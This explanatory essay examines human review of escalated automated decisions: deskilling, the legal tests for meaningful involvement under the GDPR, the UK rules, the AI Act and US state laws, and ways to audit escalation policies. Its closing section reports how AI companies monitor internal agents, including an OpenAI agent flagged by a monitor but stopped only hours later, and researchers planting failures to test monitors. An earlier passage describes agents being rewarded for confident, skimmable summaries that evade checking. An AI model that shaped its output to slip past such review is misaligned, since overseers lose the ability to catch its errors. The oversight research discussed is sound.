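Even with enough staff, an office that gives people only hard cases may gradually make them worse at deciding those cases. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi restate it in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. The more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose their skills and their grasp of the situation, which leaves them least prepared for the rare emergencies when they are most needed.

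The benefits office would have this problem when it replaces its caseworker, because her successor may see only the unusual bank statements and have little sense of what a normal one looks like.

Evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Sánchez cites a randomised trial in which AI that highlights possible growths raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. But in a 2025 study he also reviews, the detection rate in colonoscopies done without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after doctors began using AI routinely.

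That would be a serious loss, but the study compared two periods without randomly assigning doctors or patients. Other changes between the periods, such as a different mix of patients, could explain part of the fall. Sánchez concludes that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting such effects are.

The study also tested something different from escalation, because AI assisted these doctors with their ordinary work. A caseworker who receives only escalated claims decides many hard claims without a ready answer, and she might get better at them. Bainbridge's problem is worse where escalations are rare, as when someone watches an agent for weeks before it needs help, or where new staff have no ordinary cases to learn from.

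Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply the problem to AI agents and make the stronger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who delegate work to an agent have fewer occasions to look for evidence and weigh alternatives. Programmers become less familiar with the code they must review, and beginners may never learn to write it. The paper also describes a possible feedback loop in which developers treat users' approvals as a sign of success, so approvals by tired users reward agents for confident summaries that are easy to skim, and the next version is harder to check.

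This is a position paper, and its evidence for lasting harm comes largely from early studies and users' own reports. The feedback loop is a prediction. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine returns something to evaluate, while an agent prompts its user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. That explains why adapting could be harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt.

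Some of their remedies are for developers, who could let an agent finish a sensible unit of work before asking for review, and have software check whatever needs no judgement. The rest are for employers, who could have staff regularly do the underlying work without AI, rotate them between assisted and unassisted tasks, enforce breaks and drop targets that reward fast approval. Employers could also track whether reviewers spend less time per case or stop asking for evidence, although the paper describes this as a form of workplace surveillance.

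The paper does not test these measures together, but MASAI happened to include one of them. Its radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide whether to read with or without AI, so they kept practising unaided. Most also read more than 5,000 scans a year. The trial did not measure whether this preserved their skills, but it shows that a busy service can rotate staff this way.

Practice takes time that an office may also need for surges. If the caseworker spent a tenth of her time deciding ordinary claims unaided, she could handle about 43 escalated claims a day instead of 48, which is still enough for an average day. But she would need about 120 working days instead of 45 to clear the backlog from the week the employer closed. An office that wants both skilled reviewers and short queues has to employ more people than its average workload requires.

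### Why screening coped and the robotaxis stalled

Screening and Waymo's service both direct human attention to selected cases, but they differ in ways that help explain the results.

| | Breast screening | Waymo during the power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Who handles the easy cases | At least one radiologist reads each scan | The car decides alone |
| How cases arrive | At a planned pace | In a sudden surge |
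| How long a case can wait | Days | Minutes at most, in traffic |
| What the person can see | The same images as the software | The situation as it reaches a remote worker |

Waymo's arrangement failed because too few answers from its remote workers arrived in time. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that their advice was bad. More skilled workers would have helped only if they were faster, and adding a full record of each journey might have slowed them down. In MASAI, by contrast, radiologists had time to read the scans, and their independent judgement kept false alarms down when the software was wrong.

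These results support sending the trader's claim to a human reviewer if she has time to read it and the trader has money to live on while he waits. They are less useful for the late claim, because no test can show whether the reviewer was right, as a biopsy can for a radiologist.

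## Would review of only some cases satisfy the law?

In MASAI, at least one radiologist still read every scan. Suppose the benefits office relies less on human review and escalates only 1,000 of its 10,000 claims, including the trader's claim and the late claim. The system's decisions on the other 9,000 take effect without anyone reading them.

Whether reviewing only some cases is enough depends on whether the law applies to each decision or to the system as a whole. Most data protection laws apply to each decision, so the office has human involvement in 1,000 decisions and none in the other 9,000, however good its caseworkers are. The EU's AI Act sets requirements for the system and the people who oversee it, and an office can meet them without having someone approve every answer. Neither approach makes human involvement depend on how hard the case is.

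### Laws that apply to each decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". It covers decisions that have legal effects or affect someone to a similar degree, such as refusing a benefit or a loan. Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining automated decision-making* that "solely" means without meaningful human involvement. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises them and protects the people affected. A public benefits office would normally have to rely on such a law.

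If a caseworker really decides the trader's claim, Article 22 does not restrict that decision. But her decision on his claim does not change the legal status of a claim she never opens.

In August 2026, the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automatic deactivations of drivers' accounts, according to the French regulator CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). Uber had suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and had suspended or permanently removed them for low customer ratings. The authority found no human intervention in these decisions, which stopped drivers from earning money on the platform. Uber says it will appeal, and Reuters' *Netherlands* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its policies include human reviews and ways to dispute a decision. That reply would help if people had reviewed the deactivations at issue before they took effect, but not if they had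 reviewed only other drivers' accounts.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on cases that drivers had brought against Uber and its rival Ola. Uber argued that its staff had examined the suspected fraud before it deactivated the drivers' accounts. The court held that Uber had not shown this involvement to be much more than symbolic, so it treated the deactivations as automated decisions. It ordered Ola to explain automated processes that included scoring drivers for the probability of fraud. After the Uber ruling, an office that relies on its caseworker's review needs some evidence of what she did.

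In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice extended Article 22 to a step before the final decision. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, had scored how likely a loan applicant was to repay, and a lender had refused the loan. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could be left without legal protection, because the bureau would say it had decided nothing and the lender could not explain the score.

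SCHUFA and the lender were separate organisations, so the ruling does not settle what happens when an office's own system advises its own caseworker. But by the same reasoning, an escalated claim could count as an automated decision if the caseworker almost always follows recommendations such as "Refuse, 71% confidence". The National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* warns businesses that routine approval of a system's recommendation is unlikely to be sufficient.

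### Britain's criteria and the trouble with spot checks

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and in February 2026 it relaxed the rules on solely automated decisions. Organisations now have more freedom to make these decisions, but they must tell people about them, allow people to respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy.

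Under the new Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making published in March, gives criteria for this involvement. The person should:

- review the decision at a point where this can actually affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
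- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks;
- take into account the data and factors on which the decision was based.

The reviewer should apply these criteria to every decision, and the organisation should record how she was involved. The ICO says that ad hoc spot checks are not sufficient, because some decisions will not be checked and so will have no meaningful human involvement. The same reason applies to a carefully drawn sample. Sampling can help the office measure its error rate, but the unread claims are still decided without meaningful human involvement.

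The caseworker also has to act before the office applies the decision to the claimant. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank sets credit limits automatically and has someone review them only if the customer challenges the result. The ICO counts those decisions as lacking meaningful human involvement.

Someone who only enters the data does not count either. If the Polish job counsellors had only entered answers, the profiles would have counted as automated under the British guidance, however much those answers influenced the results. The people who designed the system also do not count, because they finished their work long before anyone applied.

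The guidance excludes some very simple cases. If a business decides in advance which payment cards it accepts, the software that rejects the others is applying that human decision, not making its own. A benefits office could try to argue the same for a fixed savings limit. That would be harder if the system had to evaluate someone's payslips or work out what a deposit was for. The ICO gives automatic assessment of benefit entitlement through profiling as an example of a solely automated decision.

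Having the caseworker approve all 10,000 claims would not bring them within the criteria, because in 40 hours she would have only 14 seconds per claim, which is not enough to consider the data behind it. If the office will not pay for longer reviews, it has to treat the unread claims as automated and provide the safeguards.

Organisations do not always know whether their decisions count as solely automated. Chambers reports that the ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many of those using automated recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions.

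The guidance may still change. The consultation on it closed on 29 May 2026, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* said the ICO planned a final version for the summer, but none seems to have appeared by early December. A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, is not expected to take effect before 2027.

California's privacy regulations use a similar three-part test. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the system's output, analyse it along with any other information relevant to the decision, and have the authority to change the decision. These rules cover businesses, so they can apply to a private lender but not to a public benefits office. If a lender has someone properly assess 1,000 applications, the rules still apply to the 9,000 that nobody assesses. The lender must let applicants opt out of automated decisions unless an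 exception applies, such as the one for businesses that offer an appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the result. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

California's wording is stricter than the British draft in one respect, because it covers "any other information" that is relevant, which would include the trader's sentence about the loan. The ICO wants the reviewer to consider the data on which the decision was based. The system had missed that sentence, so its recommendation was not based on it, and a caseworker could follow the ICO's wording literally and still refuse him.

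### What the AI Act requires of the whole system

Under the GDPR, enough human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22. Under the AI Act, however, human oversight is a requirement for high-risk systems and does not remove a system from that class. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 confirm this. The office therefore could not avoid the Act's requirements by escalating more claims.

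Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output "in any particular situation" and to halt it safely. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and the measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

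With one exception, the Act does not require a person to approve each output. When a remote biometric system identifies someone, for example from a camera image of their face, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for police, migration, border and asylum work. If Article 14 already required a person to check every output, lawmakers would have had less reason to add this rule.

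The overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, a modest demand that may not prevent the bias. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals explicitly warned about a biased AI followed it as readily as others followed a fair one. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a journal article, criticises the provision for placing the duty on suppliers, because the system's design and the reviewer's working conditions also cause the bias. It also examines how hard the duty is to enforce. A regulator can check whether a manual mentions automation bias, but it would have more trouble proving that a caseworker was unaware of it at a particular time.

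The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It leaves organisations free to organise their own resources for this purpose and does not specify which cases those people should read. Organisations must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, which would help anyone trying to find out later why a claim was never escalated.

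These requirements do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026 because technical standards were late and countries were slow to set up their authorities. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit assessment. Eligibility for public benefits is also on that list.
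- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices and lifts.

A system in use before the relevant date generally has to meet the requirements only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although a separate rule covers systems meant for public authorities. Article 22 of the GDPR already applies, so for now it is the stronger constraint on an EU office that lets software refuse claims.

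### One escalation policy under both kinds of law

The same office can now be placed under each law in turn.

| | The 1,000 claims a caseworker decides | The 9,000 claims the system decides |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Human decisions, if her review is real | Lawful only under an exception, with safeguards |
| UK GDPR, Article 22A | Human decisions, if her involvement is meaningful | Generally allowed, with information, a response, human intervention and a right to contest |
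| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Covered by the duty to oversee the system | Covered by the same duty, without approval of each claim |

Suppose the office reverses its policy, so that caseworkers read 1,000 claims with tidy payslips and the system alone decides the trader's claim and the late claim. Under the GDPR and its British version, the table stays the same and only the people in each column change. The office could leave the hard cases out of review and still comply with both laws, provided that it had a legal basis for its automated decisions and offered the safeguards.

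The AI Act gives a critic more grounds for objection. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise the risks that remain after the other safeguards, and in this office most of the wrong decisions are in the ambiguous files. If the caseworkers never open those files, they are poorly placed to detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", as they are meant to under the Act. They also cannot easily reverse an output in a "particular situation" that nobody has told them about. This argument seems good, but it relies on the Article's purpose, because the wording doesn't mention ambiguous or disputed cases. An office could reply that it monitors overall error rates, keeps a stop button and reviews any decision on request. The Commission planned guidelines on the high-risk requirements for 2026, which could clarify the answer.

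Escalation can also remove some of a claimant's legal protection. Data protection law gives claimants a right to human intervention when the system decides alone. When a caseworker decides the trader's claim, he loses that right because a human has supposedly already intervened. He may still be able to appeal under benefits law. But if the caseworker clicked "refuse" without reading his messages, he has to persuade someone that her involvement was not meaningful before he can claim the right to human intervention, and the office holds the evidence.

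### Rules that begin with a refusal

Some newer American laws require human review of decisions that go against people. Arizona's *House Bill 2175* (2025), which took effect after 30 June 2026, requires a health insurer's medical director to individually review a denial based on medical necessity before the insurer issues it. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. The same rule applies when an insurer refuses to authorise a treatment in advance on these grounds.

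An earlier version would have banned the use of AI for such denials, according to a summary from the Arizona House of Representatives, but the law as passed does not mention AI. One advantage is that an insurer cannot escape the rule by arguing that its software isn't AI. The rule also treats a recommendation from a nurse or an outside contractor the same as one from a model.

Of all these laws, Arizona's comes closest to requiring a person in the hard cases. Medical necessity is often a matter of judgement, and a doctor must make any decision to deny a contested request on that ground. The rule applies whether or not the system classified the case as hard, so it also covers requests that the system would wrongly refuse with high confidence. The system can approve requests automatically, which is reasonable if the main danger is that patients will go without treatment.

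Requiring review of every refusal can leave little time for each one. If the benefits office had the same rule and its system proposed refusing 2,000 claims a year, a caseworker with 40 hours to review them would have 72 seconds for each. Many of those refusals would be easy, such as one for an applicant with savings far above the limit. Arizona's law sets no minimum time for a review, so how thorough a review must be depends largely on how strictly regulators read "independent medical judgment". A rule about refusals also wouldn't cover overpayments. If the system paid the trader too much, nobody would have to check the decision until the office demanded the money back.

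The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions from 1 January 2027 in several areas, including jobs, loans, housing, insurance and public benefits. It requires a review only after the decision, and only if the person asks. It defines "meaningful human review" in more detail than most laws. The reviewer must be trained for the task, have authority to approve, change or override the decision, and understand the main factors behind the output and its limitations. She must also consider "relevant, available primary evidence" and must not default to the system's answer. A caseworker who read only the summary of the trader's claim would probably fail this test, because the trader's message and bank statements are the primary evidence.

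The right has several limits. The organisation has to provide the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Hard files take longest to review, so a company could use this phrase to avoid the reviews that would matter most. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, usually after giving the organisation 60 days to correct the problem. The act applies to organisations "doing business in Colorado", and its definitions don't settle whether that includes a public benefits office. The attorney general has to adopt rules on the right to review by 1 January, and the National Law Review said in August that the rules might arrive close to that date.

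The act also does not cover a tool that someone uses solely to summarise, organise or route information for human review of administrative work. The exclusion makes sense for software that puts documents in order. But a summary that left out the trader's loan could determine the outcome of his claim without containing any recommendation, and he might then have no right to a review under this act.

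### Which hard cases the law reaches

German administrative law comes closer to using difficulty as the test. Since 2017, authorities have generally been able to issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision allows it and the decision involves no discretion or margin of assessment. A separate provision for social benefits allows full automation if there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. The authority must also consider relevant facts from the claimant that the automated procedure would miss.

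That provision fits the trader's case, since his sentence about the loan is such a fact. The office must still work out when there is "reason" for an official to step in, which is the problem every escalation policy has to solve. The general rule about discretion also misses some contested cases. German courts treat many vague legal terms as having one correct application, so two caseworkers could disagree about such a term even though the law gives neither any discretion.

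Other laws cover some hard cases by regulating features those cases often have, such as sensitive data or high stakes. The British rules restrict automated decisions that use sensitive information, including health data. If the woman with the late claim had been ill herself, the office could not have let its system decide on the basis of her illness unless she had explicitly consented or the office met stricter legal conditions. In October 2026 the ICO said that approval thresholds for AI agents should be proportionate to what an agent can do with personal data, according to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026). This would send high-stakes actions to a person, but an ambiguous low-stakes claim could still go through without human review.

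For most hard cases, then, the law relies on the claimant to object, which can leave many errors uncorrected. In the earlier example, the system made 300 errors in ambiguous claims. Suppose the office reads only easy files, 200 of those errors leave the claimant worse off, and a quarter of these claimants contest the decision. A caseworker then sees 50 wrong decisions. If she catches half, the office corrects 25, compared with the 150 it would have corrected by reading the ambiguous files before sending the letters. She might catch more than half, because people who contest a decision often bring new evidence, but she could catch at most 50.

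How many people object depends partly on what they learn from the letter. Colorado will require a plain description of the system's role within 30 days of an adverse decision, along with an explanation of how to ask for a review. This will help people who would not otherwise know that software was involved, but not those who read the letter and accept the decision.

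## How can one test whether an escalation policy works?

An office that waits for claimants to object learns only about the errors they notice and contest. To test the escalation policy, the office or an outside auditor or regulator has to find out which wrong decisions never reached a caseworker, whether caseworkers really judged the claims they received, and whether their decisions changed anything. No single measure is enough, because each can look good when the policy is failing.

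### The errors nobody escalated

The office's records contain a caseworker's decision only for the claims that the system sent her. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes the general problem, using bail as an example. A court finds out whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases him. Judges don't release people at random, so the outcomes for released defendants are a poor guide to what the others would have done. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), medical researchers have long studied a closely related problem called "verification bias". It arises when doctors establish the true diagnosis only for the patients they chose to test further.

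In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls facing this problem while advising a company that made small loans. The company knew which of its borrowers had repaid, so he could test an AI system that was stricter than the loan officers, but not one that would have lent to people they had turned away. Similarly, an office can use past reviews to test a plan to escalate fewer claims, because it knows what caseworkers changed in the claims it would stop escalating. But it can't use them to find out what it would gain by escalating more.

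An escalation policy can look perfect if the office checks only the escalated cases. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) describes a test in which an AI agent judged 60 possible frauds. A rule applied afterward would have sent two of them to a person. The agent had been wrong about both, so neither escalation would have been unnecessary. But 19 of its other 58 verdicts were also wrong, which could be seen only because the right answer was known for every case. The rule was written after the results were known and the sample was artificially balanced, so the numbers don't predict how the agent would perform in practice.

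The MASAI trial of breast screening could count interval cancers because many missed cancers eventually become apparent. But a wrongly refused claimant may give up, so the office has to look for its missed errors by having someone decide again a random sample of the claims it did not escalate.

### What 300 files can show

In the earlier example, the office escalated 1,000 of its 10,000 claims. Suppose it now draws 300 at random from the other 9,000, and experienced staff find three errors. That is 1%, which suggests about 90 errors among the 9,000. But another sample of 300 might easily have contained one error or six. An exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%, or roughly 19 to 260 errors.

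If the escalated claims contained 300 errors, the office can estimate what share of all errors its policy sent to a person.

| Errors among the 9,000 | Errors in all | Share escalated |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 319 | 94% |
| 90 | 390 | 77% |
| 260 | 560 | 54% |

The same audit result could therefore have come from a very good policy or from one that misses nearly half of the errors. Escalating an error also doesn't ensure that it gets corrected, since caseworkers in the earlier example caught only half of the errors they received.

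For the same reason, the office cannot find the figure of 300 by counting overrides. Its caseworkers would have made only 150. Lawyers face a similar problem when they search large collections for relevant documents. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) describes how to estimate the share of relevant documents they have found by sampling both the documents the search retrieved and those it did not. The office could likewise draw a second sample from its escalated claims and have people check those more carefully than usual. This would add some uncertainty to the percentages in the table.

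Finding no errors in the 300 files would be less reassuring than it sounds. If the office had sent out 90 wrong letters, 1% of its 9,000 decisions, a sample of 300 would still contain none of them about one time in twenty.

A larger sample narrows the range slowly. Finding twelve errors in 1,200 files would again give an estimate of 90 errors, with a range of about 47 to 157, but the office would then read more files for the audit than the 1,000 it escalates. It could instead combine smaller samples from several audits, as long as the system and the claims had changed little between them. Lawyers once developed what *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) calls an "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, because that number gives a margin of error of two percentage points. A benefits office should instead base its sample size on how many wrong decisions it could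 tolerate missing.

A good average can also hide a badly treated group. If 180 of the 9,000 claims come from market traders, a sample of 300 will contain about six traders' claims, too few to reveal much. The office could sample traders separately, then weight each group by its share of all claims when it calculates the overall error rate. The people who check the sample can miss errors too, so they need more time than ordinary reviewers. Britain's data protection regulator doesn't accept spot checks as human involvement in the decisions nobody read, but the office can still use the checks to measure its errors.

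An auditor comparing escalation policies should set the same reliability target for each and measure how much human review each needs to reach it. Neither a system's accuracy nor its escalation rate shows how well it chooses which cases to escalate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%.

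### Planting errors for reviewers to find

An auditor can test a caseworker by giving her a file with a wrong recommendation and seeing whether she catches it. Many airports test their baggage screeners in a similar way all day. Their X-ray machines project stored images of guns, knives or bombs onto images of real bags and record whether the screener reports the threat. Screeners at one European airport spotted 88% of these images (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum score to retrain and pass a test before they resume screening.

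*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) recommends similar tests for people who review AI agents' work. It also points to American clinical laboratories, which must process samples whose results regulators know but don't tell them.

A high score can mean that screeners recognise the fakes. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of the projected images. About 34% looked flawed or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. This was true of 65% of threats projected onto loose items in trays, but only 8% of those projected onto bags. The researchers conclude that the method still serves its purpose. A benefits office would have a similar problem if its planted payslips all used the same unusual font.

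Errors are also easier to miss when they are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which people searching images missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that trained radiologists and airport screeners are also susceptible to this effect.

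Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to say they had found one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. The larger studies found smaller shifts, so the average shift may be exaggerated. All the studies were of visual search, so the percentages may not apply to reading claims.

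Suppose 1% of the recommendations on easy claims are wrong and the auditor plants errors in another 10%. The caseworker then sees errors often and may become more inclined to report them, so her score would overstate what she would catch in an ordinary week. Planting fewer errors avoids this but makes the result less precise. If she catches 20 of 40 planted errors, her true catch rate could be anywhere from 34% to 66%.

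Planted errors seem to measure attention better than they restore it. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also produced more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. Any alertness that follows a mistake may also fade quickly. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people overseeing a coding agent resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between.

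A caseworker who rejected every recommendation would catch every planted error, so the auditor also has to count the correct recommendations she overturns. Some test claims should enter the system at the start, as ordinary applications do. If the system decides 100 of these wrongly and escalates 60, and the caseworker catches 30, her catch rate is 50%, but 70 wrong decisions would still go out. Pistillo and colleagues propose reporting this combined miss rate, here 70%, which counts both the errors the software fails to escalate and those the reviewer fails to catch.

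### Second readings, time and override rates

Planted errors are artificial, but an auditor can also test judgement on real claims with a blind second review, in which another caseworker decides the claim without seeing the system's answer or the first caseworker's decision. The EDPS reports that police in Spain followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. A blind second review could help show whether the officers deferred to the system or the system was usually right.

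If officers who had not seen the recommendations reached the same answers 95% of the time, the high agreement would be no cause for concern. If they did so only 80% of the time, the recommendations probably influenced the officers who saw them. That influence could still have been beneficial, so someone would have to examine the cases where the two groups differed, preferably without knowing which group gave which answer.

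Time per case is easier to collect and can expose reviews too short to be real, such as 14 seconds on a ten-page file. An average can hide these reviews, because a caseworker who spends ten seconds on half of her files and 20 minutes on the others averages about ten minutes. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who detected a defect tended to spend longer on the task. But a caseworker may also have left the file open while she answered the telephone, so time is more useful for identifying bad reviews than for confirming that a review was careful.

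Override rates are even easier to misread. In the table below, two caseworkers each review the same 1,000 ambiguous claims, 300 of which the system got wrong. Each overrides the system 150 times, but one changes only wrong answers, while the other picks which claims to override at random.

| | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 300 |
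| Careful caseworker | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| Random caseworker | 45 | 105 | 360 |

Two review processes can both have an override rate of 15%, even though one halves the number of errors and the other leaves more errors than there were without review. A low override rate is equally ambiguous, because careless reviewers approve almost everything, and so do careful reviewers when errors are rare.

Splitting the rate by difficulty helps. On 1,000 easy files, the careful caseworker would make about eight changes, while the random one would again make 150. But the office has to judge difficulty by something other than the system's confidence, or confident errors will count as easy files. It could use disagreement between blind readers. Even then, someone who overrode only difficult-looking files, but chose among them at random, would produce the expected pattern. An auditor has to check samples of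 both overrides and approvals to find out whether the overrides improve decisions.

### What happens after an override

A correct override helps the trader only if the office pays him. An auditor can follow a sample of overrides to the payment or letter and record how many took effect, how long they took and whether a manager reversed any.

It can take a long time to stop an AI agent even when a person reviews the case promptly. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which an automated monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took another 2.5 hours to stop the run. This response would have scored as excellent on a measure of how fast people open flagged cases. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report the full time from the agent's action to the remedy, including the wait for a flag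 and the wait for a reviewer.

Overrides should also lead to repairs. If caseworkers correct the same misread payslip layout 40 times in a month, the office has failed to fix its software, even if the caseworkers' record looks impressive. An auditor could group overrides by cause and check whether each common cause became rarer after the office learned about it. Blind review could show whether a falling override rate meant that the errors had disappeared or that caseworkers had stopped reporting them.

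Appeals provide an outside check, but they are selective in the same way as the office's own records. Suppose 20 of 2,000 refused claimants appeal and ten of them win. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so the 50% success rate doesn't mean half of all refusals were wrong. A low success rate wouldn't prove the refusals were right either, because the people with the best grounds might have been too ill to appeal, or the appeal body might have deferred to the office. The office could learn more by offering a fresh review to a random sample of refused claimants.

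### Contested claims without an answer key

A sample can show how many hard claims, like the late one from the woman who nursed her father, the system decides alone, but it cannot establish the error rate on them. Suppose two caseworkers independently read each of the 300 sampled claims and disagree on 12 of them, even after confirming the facts. That is 4%, which suggests about 360 disagreements among the 9,000 claims, with a range of roughly 190 to 620. The number of contested claims is probably higher, because two readers will sometimes agree on a claim that other caseworkers would disagree about.

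The next test is consistency. The office can give several caseworkers the same late claim with the names removed and compare their decisions. It can also change a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the claimant's nationality, and see whether the decisions change. Even people who wrote the criteria can disagree considerably. Two researchers selected studies for *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, and after reading the full texts, their agreement on which to include scored only 0.28, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They attributed this to borderline studies and settled the conflicts by discussion.

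An office could achieve perfect consistency by refusing every late claim. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) makes the general point that people may agree because of their expertise, but they can also agree and be wrong. So the auditor also has to read the caseworkers' reasons. A useful reason refers to the facts of the claim and explains why they were or weren't enough. If the same paragraph appears in every refusal, the caseworkers may not have considered the differences between claimants. The EDPS says that people who make discretionary decisions need criteria for a good decision, and an auditor could assess the reasons against those criteria.

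The last test is whether the office changes its practice after an appeal body rejects its reason for refusing a claim. If the appeal body decides that caring for a dying parent excuses a delay, the office should stop refusing claims for such delays and review those it has already refused. Paying only the person who appealed corrects one decision but leaves the office's reasoning unchanged for everyone else. An auditor can count how many claims the office reopened.

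### A threshold set to fit the staff

Each of these measures becomes less reliable when managers have something to gain from it. A target for agreement encourages caseworkers to approve, and a target for overrides encourages them to make trivial changes. An office can also change which claims it escalates until the results look manageable.

From 2009 to 2014, U.S. Bank limited the number of alerts from its software for detecting suspicious transactions according to how many its staff could handle. The limits did not follow the level of risk, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* (2018). As late as 2012, the bank had about 30 investigators and more than $340 billion in assets.

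The bank also ran a sensible test, in which investigators examined a sample of transactions just below the alert limits to see what the alerts missed. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), from the US Treasury's financial crimes agency, records that in the year to November 2011, an average of 50% of the tested transactions led to a report of suspicious activity. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but in April 2012 the bank stopped the tests instead, and officials concealed the limits from its main regulator. When the bank later re-examined six months of activity, it generated 24,179 more alerts and filed 2,121 reports. It agreed to pay $528 million to settle the criminal case and related penalties, and another $70 million to FinCEN, for these and other failures.

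The bank had sampled the unexamined transactions closest to the threshold, where problems were likely to be most common, so the 50% figure did not mean that half of all unexamined transactions were suspicious. Such a sample helps an organisation decide whether to move its threshold, but estimating the total it is missing requires a random sample of everything below the threshold.

Limited staff are not in themselves evidence of gaming, since no office can review everything. An honest office would report how many errors it estimates are in the cases it doesn't review. It would also record when and why it changed the review threshold, so that an auditor could check whether the changes coincided with staff shortages. And it would let someone independent draw the sample. In 2010, a regulator found that the person who had validated U.S. Bank's monitoring software was also primarily responsible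 for it.

### Who publishes the results

The EDPS recommends that institutions share test results showing how well their human oversight performs. Few seem to do so in enough detail for outsiders to judge it. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, a review of 44 studies, found that many proposed designs or prototypes for monitoring and auditing, but fewer evaluated them in realistic use. The breast screening trials are an exception because they published both the errors people caught and many of those they missed.

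AI companies have begun to publish figures on how they review their internal agents, and Pistillo and colleagues collect several. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of these after software has filtered and summarised them. OpenAI's figures imply that it escalated between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding agents' sessions for review. These figures measure how much people read, but not what they catch or what the unread transcripts contain.

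Apollo Research, where Pistillo and colleagues work, has planted failures to test automated monitors at both companies. They report that nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers who receive the flags. Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers measured how well people approve an agent's commands, not how well they review flags. Anthropic says it did not extensively evaluate the summarising and human review steps, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work.
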